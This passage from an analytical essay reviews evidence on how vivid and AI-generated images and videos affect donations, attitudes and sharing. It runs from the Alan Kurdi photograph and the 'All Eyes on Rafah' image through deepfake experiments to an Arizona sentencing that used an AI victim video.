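The number of gifts per day rose more than 100-fold. The amount of money rose less, so the average gift must have fallen by almost half. The surge therefore came from many more people giving.

Daily donations fell by almost four-fifths between the first week and the second. By the sixth week they were no longer reliably higher than before the photograph, although large numbers of Syrians were still applying for asylum in Sweden. Monthly giving lasted longer. Monthly donor sign-ups rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January. (The published cancellation rate, 0.02%, would be less than one person, so it may be a typo for 2%.) A brief emotional reaction can have lasting results if people can make a commitment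 while they still feel it.

Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", a common spelling of the boy's name, also jumped after the photograph appeared and then declined, but stayed above their August level through September. Searches measure interest rather than sympathy, since people who oppose immigration also look up news about refugees.

By the time Alan drowned, the war in Syria had killed about 250,000 people, and reports of the rising death toll had not produced a comparable response. But the death toll had risen gradually over more than four years, whereas the photograph was sudden news, and charities could appeal for money while people were talking about it. This difference in timing may partly explain the larger response, so the comparison doesn't show that a picture is more persuasive than a death toll.

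This may also explain why donations surged even though a child's name and picture added almost nothing in the large experiments, where everyone read an appeal. In September 2015, the photograph probably led many people to consider giving to refugees when they otherwise wouldn't have that week. A vivid image could therefore increase donations a great deal even if people who saw both found it no more persuasive than a plain appeal.

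### Other news that week

*Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?* (Heizler and Israeli, 2024) describes as circumstantial the link that Slovic and colleagues drew in 2017 between the photograph and the Swedish donations. Refugees were already the main news story in Europe. On 27 August, Austrian police had found the bodies of 71 people in an abandoned lorry. Four days later, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told Germans they could manage the arrivals. On the night of 4 September, Germany and Austria agreed to admit thousands of refugees stranded in Hungary. Any of these events could have led people to donate or think differently about refugees.

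Some of the political events that followed were responses to the photograph. The British prime minister, David Cameron, said that nobody who saw the pictures could help being moved, and a few days later promised to take up to 20,000 Syrians. If a voter then became more favourable to refugees because Cameron had, the photograph would have contributed without directly persuading that voter. Comparing opinion before and after the photograph can't separate this indirect effect from direct persuasion, or either of them from the effects of events that would have happened anyway.

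### Attitudes to refugees

The European Social Survey, a large survey of attitudes, happened to be interviewing people in Portugal that summer. Heizler and Israeli compared 231 people interviewed between 10 June and the end of August with 251 interviewed between 3 September and 5 October. They looked at four sets of attitudes:

- Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 SD lower after the drowning (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.43).
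- People were less reluctant to have an immigrant as a boss or as a relative by marriage.
- Beliefs about whether immigrants take jobs, worsen crime or harm the country's culture did not change reliably. The estimate was 0.12 SD in the direction of feeling more threatened.
- Views on the skills and education that immigrants should have did not change reliably either.

The first result is about as large as the difference associated with seven more years of education. The pattern resembles that of the cigarette trial, where pictures changed smokers' feelings and behavior but barely changed their estimates of the risk. People may have become more willing to help refugees without changing their minds about what immigration does to a country.

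But the study is weak evidence that the photograph caused the change. Only about 40 of the interviews took place in the first half of September, when the photograph was most prominent, and the comparison group goes back to June. Heizler and Israeli write that they know of no other relevant events in Europe at the time, which is hard to accept given what happened in Austria, Germany and Hungary. Their checks do make a general drift in opinion less likely. Attitudes to gay and lesbian people, which the drowning should not have affected, stayed the same, and a test using an invented event on 20 June found no significant change in attitudes to immigrants. But these checks can't separate the photograph's effect from that of other refugee news in the same weeks.

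An earlier analysis of the same survey, *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration* (Heizler and Israeli, 2021), found that the change lasted a little over a month before opposition to immigration returned to its previous level. The extra donations in Sweden lasted about as long. Heizler and Israeli found no similar change in opinion after about 1,200 people drowned in two shipwrecks within a week in April 2015. They attribute the contrast to the identifiable victim effect, but the two events differed in much more than the number of victims. No single picture from the April shipwrecks became nearly as famous, and European politicians were not yet under the same pressure to respond.

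The best evidence on attitudes comes from experiments that varied whether people saw the photograph. Sohlberg, Esaiasson and Martinsson (2019) included such experiments in a series of surveys after the drowning. In September, seeing the photograph increased support for a more liberal refugee policy among people on both the left and the right. In October, its effect depended on people's political orientation.

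Sohlberg and colleagues think people had had time by then to consider what the photograph implied for policy, and so interpreted it through their existing views. This is plausible, but the political debate had also changed, as more refugees arrived and governments argued over how to share responsibility for them. Random assignment shows that the photograph had different effects in the two months, but not why. Since 95% of participants had already seen it, the experiments mostly measured the effect of seeing it again. The first viewing may have had a larger effect, which no experiment could measure.

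Other research offers some support for the early agreement across the political spectrum. In experiments with photographs of refugees, summarised on the Media@LSE blog, right-wing Swedish participants felt as much empathy for groups of men as for groups of children, but reacted particularly strongly to a child pictured alone. However, people can feel empathy without supporting a policy, and the October result suggests that the two can diverge within weeks.

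The photograph appeared less than seven weeks before a federal election in Canada. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* recounts how refugees became an important issue in the campaign and how Canada then resettled some 40,000 Syrians over two years. It cites a survey by Macklin and colleagues in which 83% of people who privately sponsored refugees said that Alan's death had influenced their decision at least somewhat. The survey covered only sponsors, who were explaining their motives afterwards, so it can't show how many would have sponsored refugees without the photograph. Still, Canada illustrates how a temporary change in opinion could have large effects if it comes just before voters or governments make a decision.

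### How "All Eyes on Rafah" spread

The AI image "All Eyes on Rafah" spread even more widely. Its slogan came from Richard Peeperkorn, a World Health Organization representative, who said in February 2024 that "all eyes" were on the southern Gaza city, where hundreds of thousands of displaced people were sheltering. In late May, an Israeli air strike and the fire that followed killed at least 45 people at a camp there, according to the Hamas-run health ministry. Within days, Instagram users had shared the image more than 47 million times, BBC's *All Eyes on Rafah* reported.

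Two people in Malaysia say they made the Rafah image. Michigan Public's *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image* (2024) reports that Zila AbKa, a science teacher, used Microsoft's Image Creator in February to generate a camp in which white tents spelled out the slogan. She added one watermark with her name and another labeling the image as AI-generated, then posted it in a Facebook group for AI art. The version that went viral in May came from Amirul Shah, a 21-year-old student. It had the same lettering and arrangement of tents, but it also had snow-capped mountains and lacked both of AbKa's watermarks. She believes he cropped her image and used AI to extend the background, but he denies copying it.

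The image contains no bodies, blood, names or recognisable people, and it shows snowy mountains, which the real Rafah doesn't have. It is not very vivid by the definition most researchers use, because although it is a picture, it has almost no emotional detail and nobody to identify with. Some critics complained that it sanitised the war. Journalists in Gaza were posting real footage at the time, but it reached far fewer people.

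The image's lack of graphic content may have helped it spread. Shah said that Instagram had removed graphic pictures of the war that he posted earlier, and that real photographs and videos of the war tended to have limited reach. Paul Reilly, a media researcher at the University of Glasgow, told the BBC that non-graphic images are easier to share because they are less likely to break the platform's rules. According to 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah’s Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine*, AI-generated imitations soon went viral too, while content filters regularly hid real images of death and suffering in Gaza. The most vivid version of a message may therefore reach the fewest people on platforms that restrict upsetting content.

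Shah had also used Instagram's "Add Yours" feature, which lets people repost a picture with a couple of clicks, and celebrities with millions of followers reposted the image. Felix Simon, the Oxford researcher who argued that attention is harder to win than agreement, told Michigan Public that AI had contributed far less than the simple slogan, the symbolism, the timing and the celebrities. Anastasia Kavada of the University of Westminster told the BBC that the timing and political context mattered most, because many people were already outraged by the strike.

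A much more vivid AI image, made in response, had the words "Where were your eyes on October 7?" and showed a gunman standing in front of a baby taken captive in Hamas's 2023 attack on Israel. Users had shared it about half a million times, roughly 1% as often as the Rafah image, when it disappeared from some accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, later said that the image did not break its rules and that some of the removals were mistakes. The comparison fits poorly with the idea that the more shocking of two images will spread further. It can't show that vividness reduced sharing, though, because the two images appealed to different groups of people and only the second was removed from some accounts.

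### Shares without a measure of attitudes

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Rafah image changed anyone's attitude to the war. Alsayd (2025) studied the image and news reports about it to understand how AI-generated imagery shapes humanitarian responses, but the study was qualitative and descriptive, so it can't establish an effect on opinion. Share counts don't measure that effect either. If Kavada is right, many people reposted the image to express an opinion they already held, and their followers may have held it too. Even someone who saw the image ten times may have learned only that their friends cared about Rafah.

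Social media figures are also a poor basis for comparing the two images. The 20 million figure for the Kurdi photograph counts people who saw it on social media, while the 47 million for Rafah counts reposts, which Instagram had made much easier by 2024. There is stronger evidence that the Kurdi photograph changed attitudes and behaviour, but only because researchers had survey and donation records to examine. The Rafah image may have had a similar effect, or none.

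The same gap exists for more recent AI images of war. BBC Verify found that AI-generated videos and fake satellite pictures of the 2026 war with Iran had received hundreds of millions of views, partly because their creators could make money from them. Views are an even weaker measure than shares, because a platform may count a view when somebody scrolls past. View counts don't show whether viewers believed a scene was real or whether it affected their opinion of the war.

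*Artificial Authenticity*, a 2026 report from the University of East Anglia (UEA), examined 171 AI-generated images from charity campaigns by 17 organisations and more than 400 public comments about them. According to GB News' *Charities 'damaging public trust' relying on artificial intelligence*, 141 comments were about the ethics or authenticity of using AI, 122 criticised the quality of the images, and only 80 engaged with the humanitarian issue. This resembles the distraction that Smith and Shaffer found with ill-fitting images, where people thought about the picture instead of the argument. However, people who comment are not typical of everyone who sees a campaign, and comments on AI images alone don't show whether photographs would have led to more discussion of the cause.

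AI can also weaken the effect of real footage. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that within five days of the start of the Iran war, people were sharing fakes as real and flagging real images as fake. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that the technology lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented facts.

A case from Sudan suggests how far such doubt can go. Supporters of the Sudanese army spread a rumour that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, had died, and dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated. Deepfake detection did not support that claim. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)* cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese media organisation, of 378 people who had seen a later video of him. Only 52.6% believed the video, which was genuine, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. The survey measures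 belief that an event happened, but it doesn't show how many people would have doubted the video without the claims about AI, and some of Hemedti's opponents probably wanted the rumour to be true.

### Emotional words, shares and clicks

The Kurdi and Rafah images were chosen because they became famous, so they can't show whether emotional content usually spreads further. Studies of ordinary posts are better suited to that question. The best known is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady et al., 2017), which analyzed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that expressed both emotion and a moral judgment, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets.

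The tweets spread more within political groups than between them. A message that circulates mainly among people who already agree with it has few opportunities to change anyone's mind. It might still make supporters angrier or more likely to vote, but retweets don't measure those effects.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn questioned the result in 2021, in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. They built a deliberately absurd rival model, which predicted retweets from the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. The model based on moral-emotional words performed no better. In large, noisy collections of posts, almost anything can correlate with sharing, and the answer may depend on choices such as which other features of a tweet researchers control for. Burton and colleagues showed that such a correlation is weak evidence that emotional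 words caused the sharing, but they did not rule out an effect.

Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis covering several million posts. They again found that each moral-emotional word in a post went with more shares, a little over 10% more on average, which is about half the original estimate. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke of one set of tweets. But the new data were also observational, so they don't fully answer the criticism. People who use such words may have more engaged followers, or may post when an event has already made people angry, as happened with Rafah.

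Experiments on headlines come closer to establishing cause. The American website Upworthy used to show visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story to test them. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headline variations, with 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

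The increase is small in absolute terms because visitors clicked on only about 1.5% of the headlines shown to them. One more negative word would bring roughly 3 or 4 extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, those associated with fear reduced them, and those associated with anger made no clear difference. Upworthy's visitors may have been unusual, since the site was known for uplifting stories with dramatic headlines.

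Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a headline with more negative words may also have differed in other ways, such as by revealing more of the story. A click also shows only that the headline made someone curious. The visitor might read and reject the story, or close the page after one sentence.

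## Video compared with text, including AI-generated video

We have no plain version of the Kurdi photograph or the Rafah image to compare them with, so we can't tell how much of their impact came from being pictures. An experiment can make such a comparison by giving one group a political message as a video and another group the same message in writing.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared video with text using 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. Their first experiment used 48 professionally made political advertisements on issues such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, including one of Donald Trump discussing testing and one showing the benefits of handwashing. Each participant was assigned three or four messages. For each message, participants were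 randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or receive nothing.

The researchers asked separately about belief and agreement. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, they asked how sure people were that Sanders had said this, and then how much they agreed with it. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
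|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video v transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | Video v transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message | Transcript v nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share | Video v transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | Video v transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that the event had happened, but it changed their opinions only slightly more than the transcript did. The advantage for attitudes was 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. The two outcomes might differ because footage of Sanders is better evidence that he spoke those words, since anybody can type a false transcript, but no better evidence that free college is a good idea.

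The gap was consistent. The largest attitude advantage for any of the 72 clips was smaller than the smallest belief advantage, and the results varied little with people's age, party or knowledge of politics. The statistical model pulled the estimates for individual clips toward the average, so the clips probably differed more than their estimates did. Still, if video were as powerful as people often assume, at least some clips should have had a large advantage over text in changing attitudes.

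### What the transcripts control for

The transcripts contained every spoken word and described the important things on screen. Because both groups received the same information, any difference between them must come from the medium, including faces, voices, music and moving pictures. The comparison is cleaner than many in the vividness literature, where the vivid version often contained extra information, but it can't show which feature of video mattered.

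A transcript is also a poor form for persuasive writing. A campaign making its case in print would write an article or a leaflet, and Wittenberg and colleagues think a more natural text would probably have narrowed the gap.

Video's advantage over text is small, but it is large relative to the effect of the text itself. Reading the transcript of a political advertisement moved attitudes by 0.07 SD compared with receiving nothing. Video added 0.08, roughly doubling the effect to about 0.15. For the COVID-19 clips, video added 0.11 to the text's 0.14. Both totals are modest, but doubling the effect would matter to a campaign that has already paid to reach a million voters, so this study should not be cited as proof that video makes no difference.

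### AI-generated video and long text

All of these clips were real footage. In *Let's Get Reel*, Smetana, Vranka and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with AI-generated video to find out whether researchers who study opinion on foreign policy should replace their written scenarios with realistic AI footage. Their preregistered experiment compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and the short text such studies normally use.

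Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video neither aroused the strongest feelings nor changed policy preferences the most. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three longer versions had more effect than the short text on every measure except how attentive people were.

The long text makes this experiment informative. If Smetana and colleagues had compared the video only with the short text, they would have found an advantage and might have credited it to the video. Because a long text can be vivid too, the result suggests that well-written prose can supply about as much emotional detail as generated footage, not that such detail is useless.

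The finding is compatible with either a small advantage for video or none. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.08 SD takes about 2,450 people in each group, and few survey experiments are that large. Foreign policy scenarios may also suit text unusually well, since readers have to follow who did what to whom.

### Attention and clicks

Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments could not scroll past a message. Before either experiment began, they had to show that they had watched and listened to a test clip. More than 40% of the people who agreed to take part in the first experiment did not pass the technical checks. The rest received whatever the researchers assigned them, so the results don't measure any advantage video has in getting people to stop and look.

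That advantage could be larger than the one the researchers measured. Suppose that 10 in 100 people stop for a video in their feed and 5 in 100 stop for a written post. If the effects on those who stop are 0.15 and 0.07 SD, as in the first experiment, the average effect on everyone who scrolls past is 0.015 SD for the video and 0.0035 for the text. The video would then be more than four times as effective overall, although it is only about twice as persuasive to the people who watch it. (Both effects would be tiny.)

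A field experiment gives some idea of how well generated video attracts attention. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, sent WhatsApp advertisements to customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. One group got a video in which an AI avatar of the brand's ambassador spoke to each customer, sometimes by name, with a message based on their purchase history. A second group got personalised pictures with text, and everyone in a third group got the same video.

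*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports an experiment with 21,328 people. The click rate for personalised avatar videos was 9.4 percentage points higher than for personalised pictures and 6.5 points higher than for a generic video. Because the pictures were also personalised, the 9.4-point difference mostly reflects the medium. The 6.5-point difference reflects personalisation, since both groups watched a video.

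These differences are large for an advertisement, but each customer saw only one ad, and personal greetings from a brand ambassador may lose their appeal once every company uses them. As with the Upworthy headlines, the clicks don't show that anyone was persuaded, in this case to buy something or think better of the company.

Cost may matter more than the size of the effect. Kapoor and Kumar estimated very roughly that 100,000 personalised videos would cost $220,000 with AI and $12 million if a celebrity recorded each one. At the AI price, political campaigns could afford personalised video even if its advantage over text were small.

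Sui (2026), in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, studied 16,572 short Instagram videos from 200 accounts belonging to candidates for American state legislatures. Strategists often urge candidates to imitate influencers, on the theory that voters will feel they know them personally. Many candidates had adopted influencers' informal visual style, which predicts more engagement on the platform, but few tried to build a personal relationship with viewers.

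Sui then ran two preregistered experiments with AI-generated videos of a candidate. Generating the videos let her change the visual style or the script while keeping the face, voice and message the same, which would be hard with a human actor. Neither the informal style nor the personal script made people feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

The experiments compared styles of video, so they can't show whether candidates would do better with text. The disadvantage may also be specific to politics, where voters are judging whether someone can do a serious job. The same style might not hurt a charity or a fraudster.

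### Political deepfakes

Many warnings concern deepfakes that show a real politician doing something disgraceful. To test whether video makes such a lie more damaging, researchers have to compare the video with the same lie in another form. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfakes about an invented scandal involving Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. In autumn 2020, they showed 5,724 Americans a news feed that resembled Facebook. Some feeds contained the scandal as video, audio or text, and others contained an impersonator's sketch, an ordinary attack ad or no fake.

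The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the same share as text, while audio deceived 44%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video also made people feel more negative about Warren, but not significantly more than the other formats did.

The video may have lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the text did. In an early version of the paper covered by Nieman Lab, people who saw the video rated her 4.5 points lower on a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer than people who saw no fake, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the text (p = 0.06). The difference between video and text is close to the 2 or 3 points in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, but it could be due to chance.

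The belief results are harder to reconcile, since video was more believable than a transcript in one study and no more believable than text in the other. Wittenberg and colleagues used genuine clips, while the deepfake in the other study was made in 2020 and may have had flaws that offset the credibility people usually give to video. People are also more suspicious of a scandal than of a senator repeating a well-known position.

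A second experiment by Barari and colleagues supports the point about suspicion. The same participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% spotted a fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. People can judge a video like that without examining the pixels, because they would expect to have heard if a president had resigned. The more shocking an invented event is, the more reason people have to doubt it, however realistic the video looks.

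Participants also rejected genuine footage that reflected badly on their own side. Half of the Republicans, but only 20% of the Democrats, believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president that they could make a deal after the election.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that video is more persuasive than text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos about a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and lowered people's intention to vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with simple editing did as much damage as deepfakes, so the harm came from video in general rather than from AI. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. The fake video of Warren might have had a less distinct effect because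 she was nationally famous and many participants probably already had firm opinions about her.

Other experiments compare a deepfake with genuine footage. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (*Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, 2020) made a five-second fake of a leading Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion on television. In October 2019, they showed 278 people either the fake or the original clip. Those who saw the fake rated the politician 4.31 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.62 among those who saw the original, a difference of about 0.3 SD. The two groups' opinions of his party did not differ reliably.

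The fake video was crude, and Dobber and colleagues admit that the mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy's. Yet only 12 of the 84 people who found the video less than credible suggested that someone had manipulated it. The control group never heard about the joke in any form, so the 0.3 SD measures the effect of an invented gaffe and can't be treated as an advantage of vividness. A newspaper report that the politician had made the joke might have hurt him just as much.

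The clear drop came among non-religious participants, although the researchers had expected the joke to do most harm among Christians, the group a campaign would target with it. Among devout Christians who had previously voted for the party, those who saw the fake did rate the politician much lower than those who didn't, but the groups had only 14 and 10 people, and the difference would not be significant by the usual two-sided test.

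*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, published in March 2026, followed people for longer but has a similar limitation. More than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people took part over a week in 2021 and saw either an altered video or a genuine political address. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the American fake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The fakes reduced support for their targets, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

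A deepfake may do harm even when people find it unconvincing. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, tested three kinds of misleading video on 802 people. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. Similarly, in the experiments on false stories about companies, people kept part of an impression after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

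### What better video might change

Much of this evidence was collected before video reached its current quality. Dobber and colleagues collected their data in 2019, Barari and colleagues in 2020, and the Pelosi experiment took place in 2021. Kapoor and Kumar used an avatar that spoke new lines over a template recording, which is much simpler than a fully generated scene. The experiments by Smetana and colleagues and by Sui, both released in September 2026, are the best guide to current tools, but neither tested a fabricated scandal.

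More realistic fakes will probably deceive more people. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it. The figure was 14% for homemade audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. But the effect on political attitudes was modest, and there was no effect for one of the two stories.

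Realism can add only so much, because no fake can look more real than genuine footage. Wittenberg and colleagues tested genuine clips, which changed attitudes by only about 0.1 SD more than a transcript did. Their study is from 2021 and contains no AI video, but it is still relevant because we should expect roughly the same advantage from a generated clip that only matches real footage of the same message.

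The limit applies to video as a medium, but AI can change both the message and its realism. It can produce a scene that nobody could have filmed, choose a different speaker for each viewer, or make a hundred versions for a campaign to test. None of these experiments shows how much those options would add to persuasion.

### Telling people that a video is AI-made

Not all political AI video is meant to deceive. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of creators in India and Taiwan, found that the Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that most of the political deepfakes in a large database were not intended to mislead viewers. For these videos, it matters whether an emotional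 scene still persuades people who know it was made with AI.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work*, describes two experiments by the marketing researchers Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee. Viewers sometimes found an emotional video advertisement eerier when they were told it was AI-generated. Those who found it eerier tended to feel weaker emotion and to view the advertisement less favourably. As with absorption in stories, the eeriness may not have caused these responses.

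In their second experiment, the reaction depended on whether AI suited the advertisement's theme. Viewers were more willing to accept odd-looking images as part of the idea when it did, and tended to suspect that the company was saving money when it didn't. In the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026), the researchers warn that a generated picture of a hurt or hungry child can make people feel tricked. Charity appeals rely heavily on such pictures, but these experiments measured reactions to advertisements, not donations or sales.

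By contrast, EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers* reports an industry study that found no significant decline in brand choice, memory of the advertisement or how much people liked it when video advertisements carried AI labels. The research company MediaScience tested four kinds of label with 900 Americans. At least some people noticed the labels, since TV Technology's *Study* reports that all four made people more aware that AI had created the advertisement. But if MediaScience divided people evenly between the four labels and a version without one, each group had only about 180 people, and the study could easily have missed a drop smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

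AI labels may affect clicks more than opinions. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* covers a study of image advertisements. The 31% is a relative fall, so a click rate of 1% would drop to about 0.7%.

Labels seem to matter less for written arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, notes that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. This may be because an argument is equally sound whoever wrote it, whereas a crying face moves people partly because they think somebody is sad. As Magee writes, "Machines do not feel, but this machine is telling me that it does." If so, a label should weaken an AI-generated plea for sympathy more than an AI-generated list of reasons. Researchers could test this by putting the same label on both.

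## The AI-generated victim statement in an Arizona sentencing

In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona judge watched a video labelled as AI-generated before deciding how long a man would spend in prison. Experiments on labelled AI video, by contrast, mostly measure what viewers think of an advertisement.

On 13 November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in a suburb of Phoenix. Pelkey, who was unarmed, had got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the first guilty verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

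### The hearing

*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) gives a detailed account of the sentencing hearing, which Judge Todd Lang held on 1 May 2025. Nearly 50 people had sent the court written victim impact statements, which describe how a crime has affected the people close to it. Ten people also spoke, while a slideshow showed Pelkey with his family, in the Army and on a church trip.

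The last speaker was Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, who played a video of nearly four minutes. Her husband and his business partner had animated a photograph of Pelkey so that he seemed to speak words Wales had written, and had added some real footage of him. The likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It then told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The script did not include a request for any particular sentence.

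Wales told Martinson that she deliberately did not have the likeness forgive Horcasitas, because only her brother could have made that choice. Lang nevertheless said, "I loved that AI," and called Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" genuine. In a post republished as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, the victims' rights scholar Paul Cassell wrote that the likeness appeared to ask for leniency, which was also more than Wales had written.

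Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Arizona's guidelines allow up to 21 years, but prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors, so the standard term of 10.5 years was also the longest Lang could impose.

### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

Horcasitas appealed. His lawyer had not objected to the video at the hearing, so the Arizona Court of Appeals reviewed it only for fundamental error, a standard that is harder for a defendant to meet. On 30 September 2026, three judges upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. They noted that no Arizona court had ruled on this kind of evidence before.

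The judges' main objection was that the video was unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion at length, they did not object to the real footage, but they held that the synthetic part presented thoughts Wales had imagined for her brother as if they were his own. In their words, it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice. If Wales had told the court that her brother would have wanted to forgive, Lang could have weighed this as a sister's opinion, which was harder to do when he heard it in Pelkey's voice.

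The state pointed out that the likeness had introduced itself as AI. But it had also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was, and the judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error". Stories about companies can continue to influence people after being discredited, which gives some reason to doubt that disclaimers work.

News coverage has blurred what the court said about emotion. The headline of Gault (2026), *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but it comes from Horcasitas's argument on appeal. The appeals judges addressed emotion mainly by comparing the video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, an earlier case in which a man had murdered a police officer. The photographs, shown at sentencing, were of the officer's children at his grave. The Arizona Supreme Court thought they came close to being unfairly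 prejudicial but allowed them. The appeals judges wrote that the AI video "crossed that line" because, unlike the photographs, it did not record anything that had happened. The photographs were also very moving, so the comparison suggests that the judges objected less to the strength of the emotion than to its source in an invented scene.

They also had to decide whether the video had affected the sentence, and they inferred from Lang's remarks that it had. He had said that he loved the video, that it seemed genuine, and that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". They acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video had influenced his reasoning, but they had "no question it played a role" and concluded that it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

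### The arguments for the video

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It also said her script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read aloud at the hearing. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly Wales's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

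One of Lang's remarks supports them. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes a transcript in which he told the family that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it". The last four words suggest that he knew he was hearing the family's view, although elsewhere he spoke as if Pelkey himself had forgiven Horcasitas.

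Prosecutors also denied that Lang had considered the video when he chose the sentence, according to an Associated Press report in Akron Legal News. Wales told Gault that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but he refers to it several times in the opinion's excerpt of his remarks. She also openly said that she wanted to sway the judge. She said that families have very little time to convey a whole life to somebody who never met the person, and that they should have every opportunity to try.

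Some lawyers agreed with her. Gary Marchant, a law professor who sits on a state committee on AI in the courts, said the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect in this case, though he could imagine cases where it would not. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reported his view in 2025, more than a year before the appeals court took the opposite view.

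Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's chief public defender, was more worried about what other families might do. She told Martinson that if a victim's likeness demanded a harsh sentence, the court might well impose one. She also doubted that anybody could know what Pelkey would have thought of his killer, because extreme trauma can change lifelong beliefs. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, suggested requiring families to disclose such videos in advance so that the defence could object. Arizona does not require this.

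### Did the video lengthen the sentence?

Jason Lamm, who defended Horcasitas at the sentencing, thinks the AI-generated victim statement affected the sentence. Lang had found three factors in Horcasitas's favour, which Lamm says included remorse and a clean record. Since the prosecutors had alleged nothing to set against them, Lamm argues, Lang must have used the victim statement to cancel them out. It is reasonable to conclude from this that something kept the sentence at the standard term, but it could have been any of the nearly 50 letters or the nine people who spoke before Wales.

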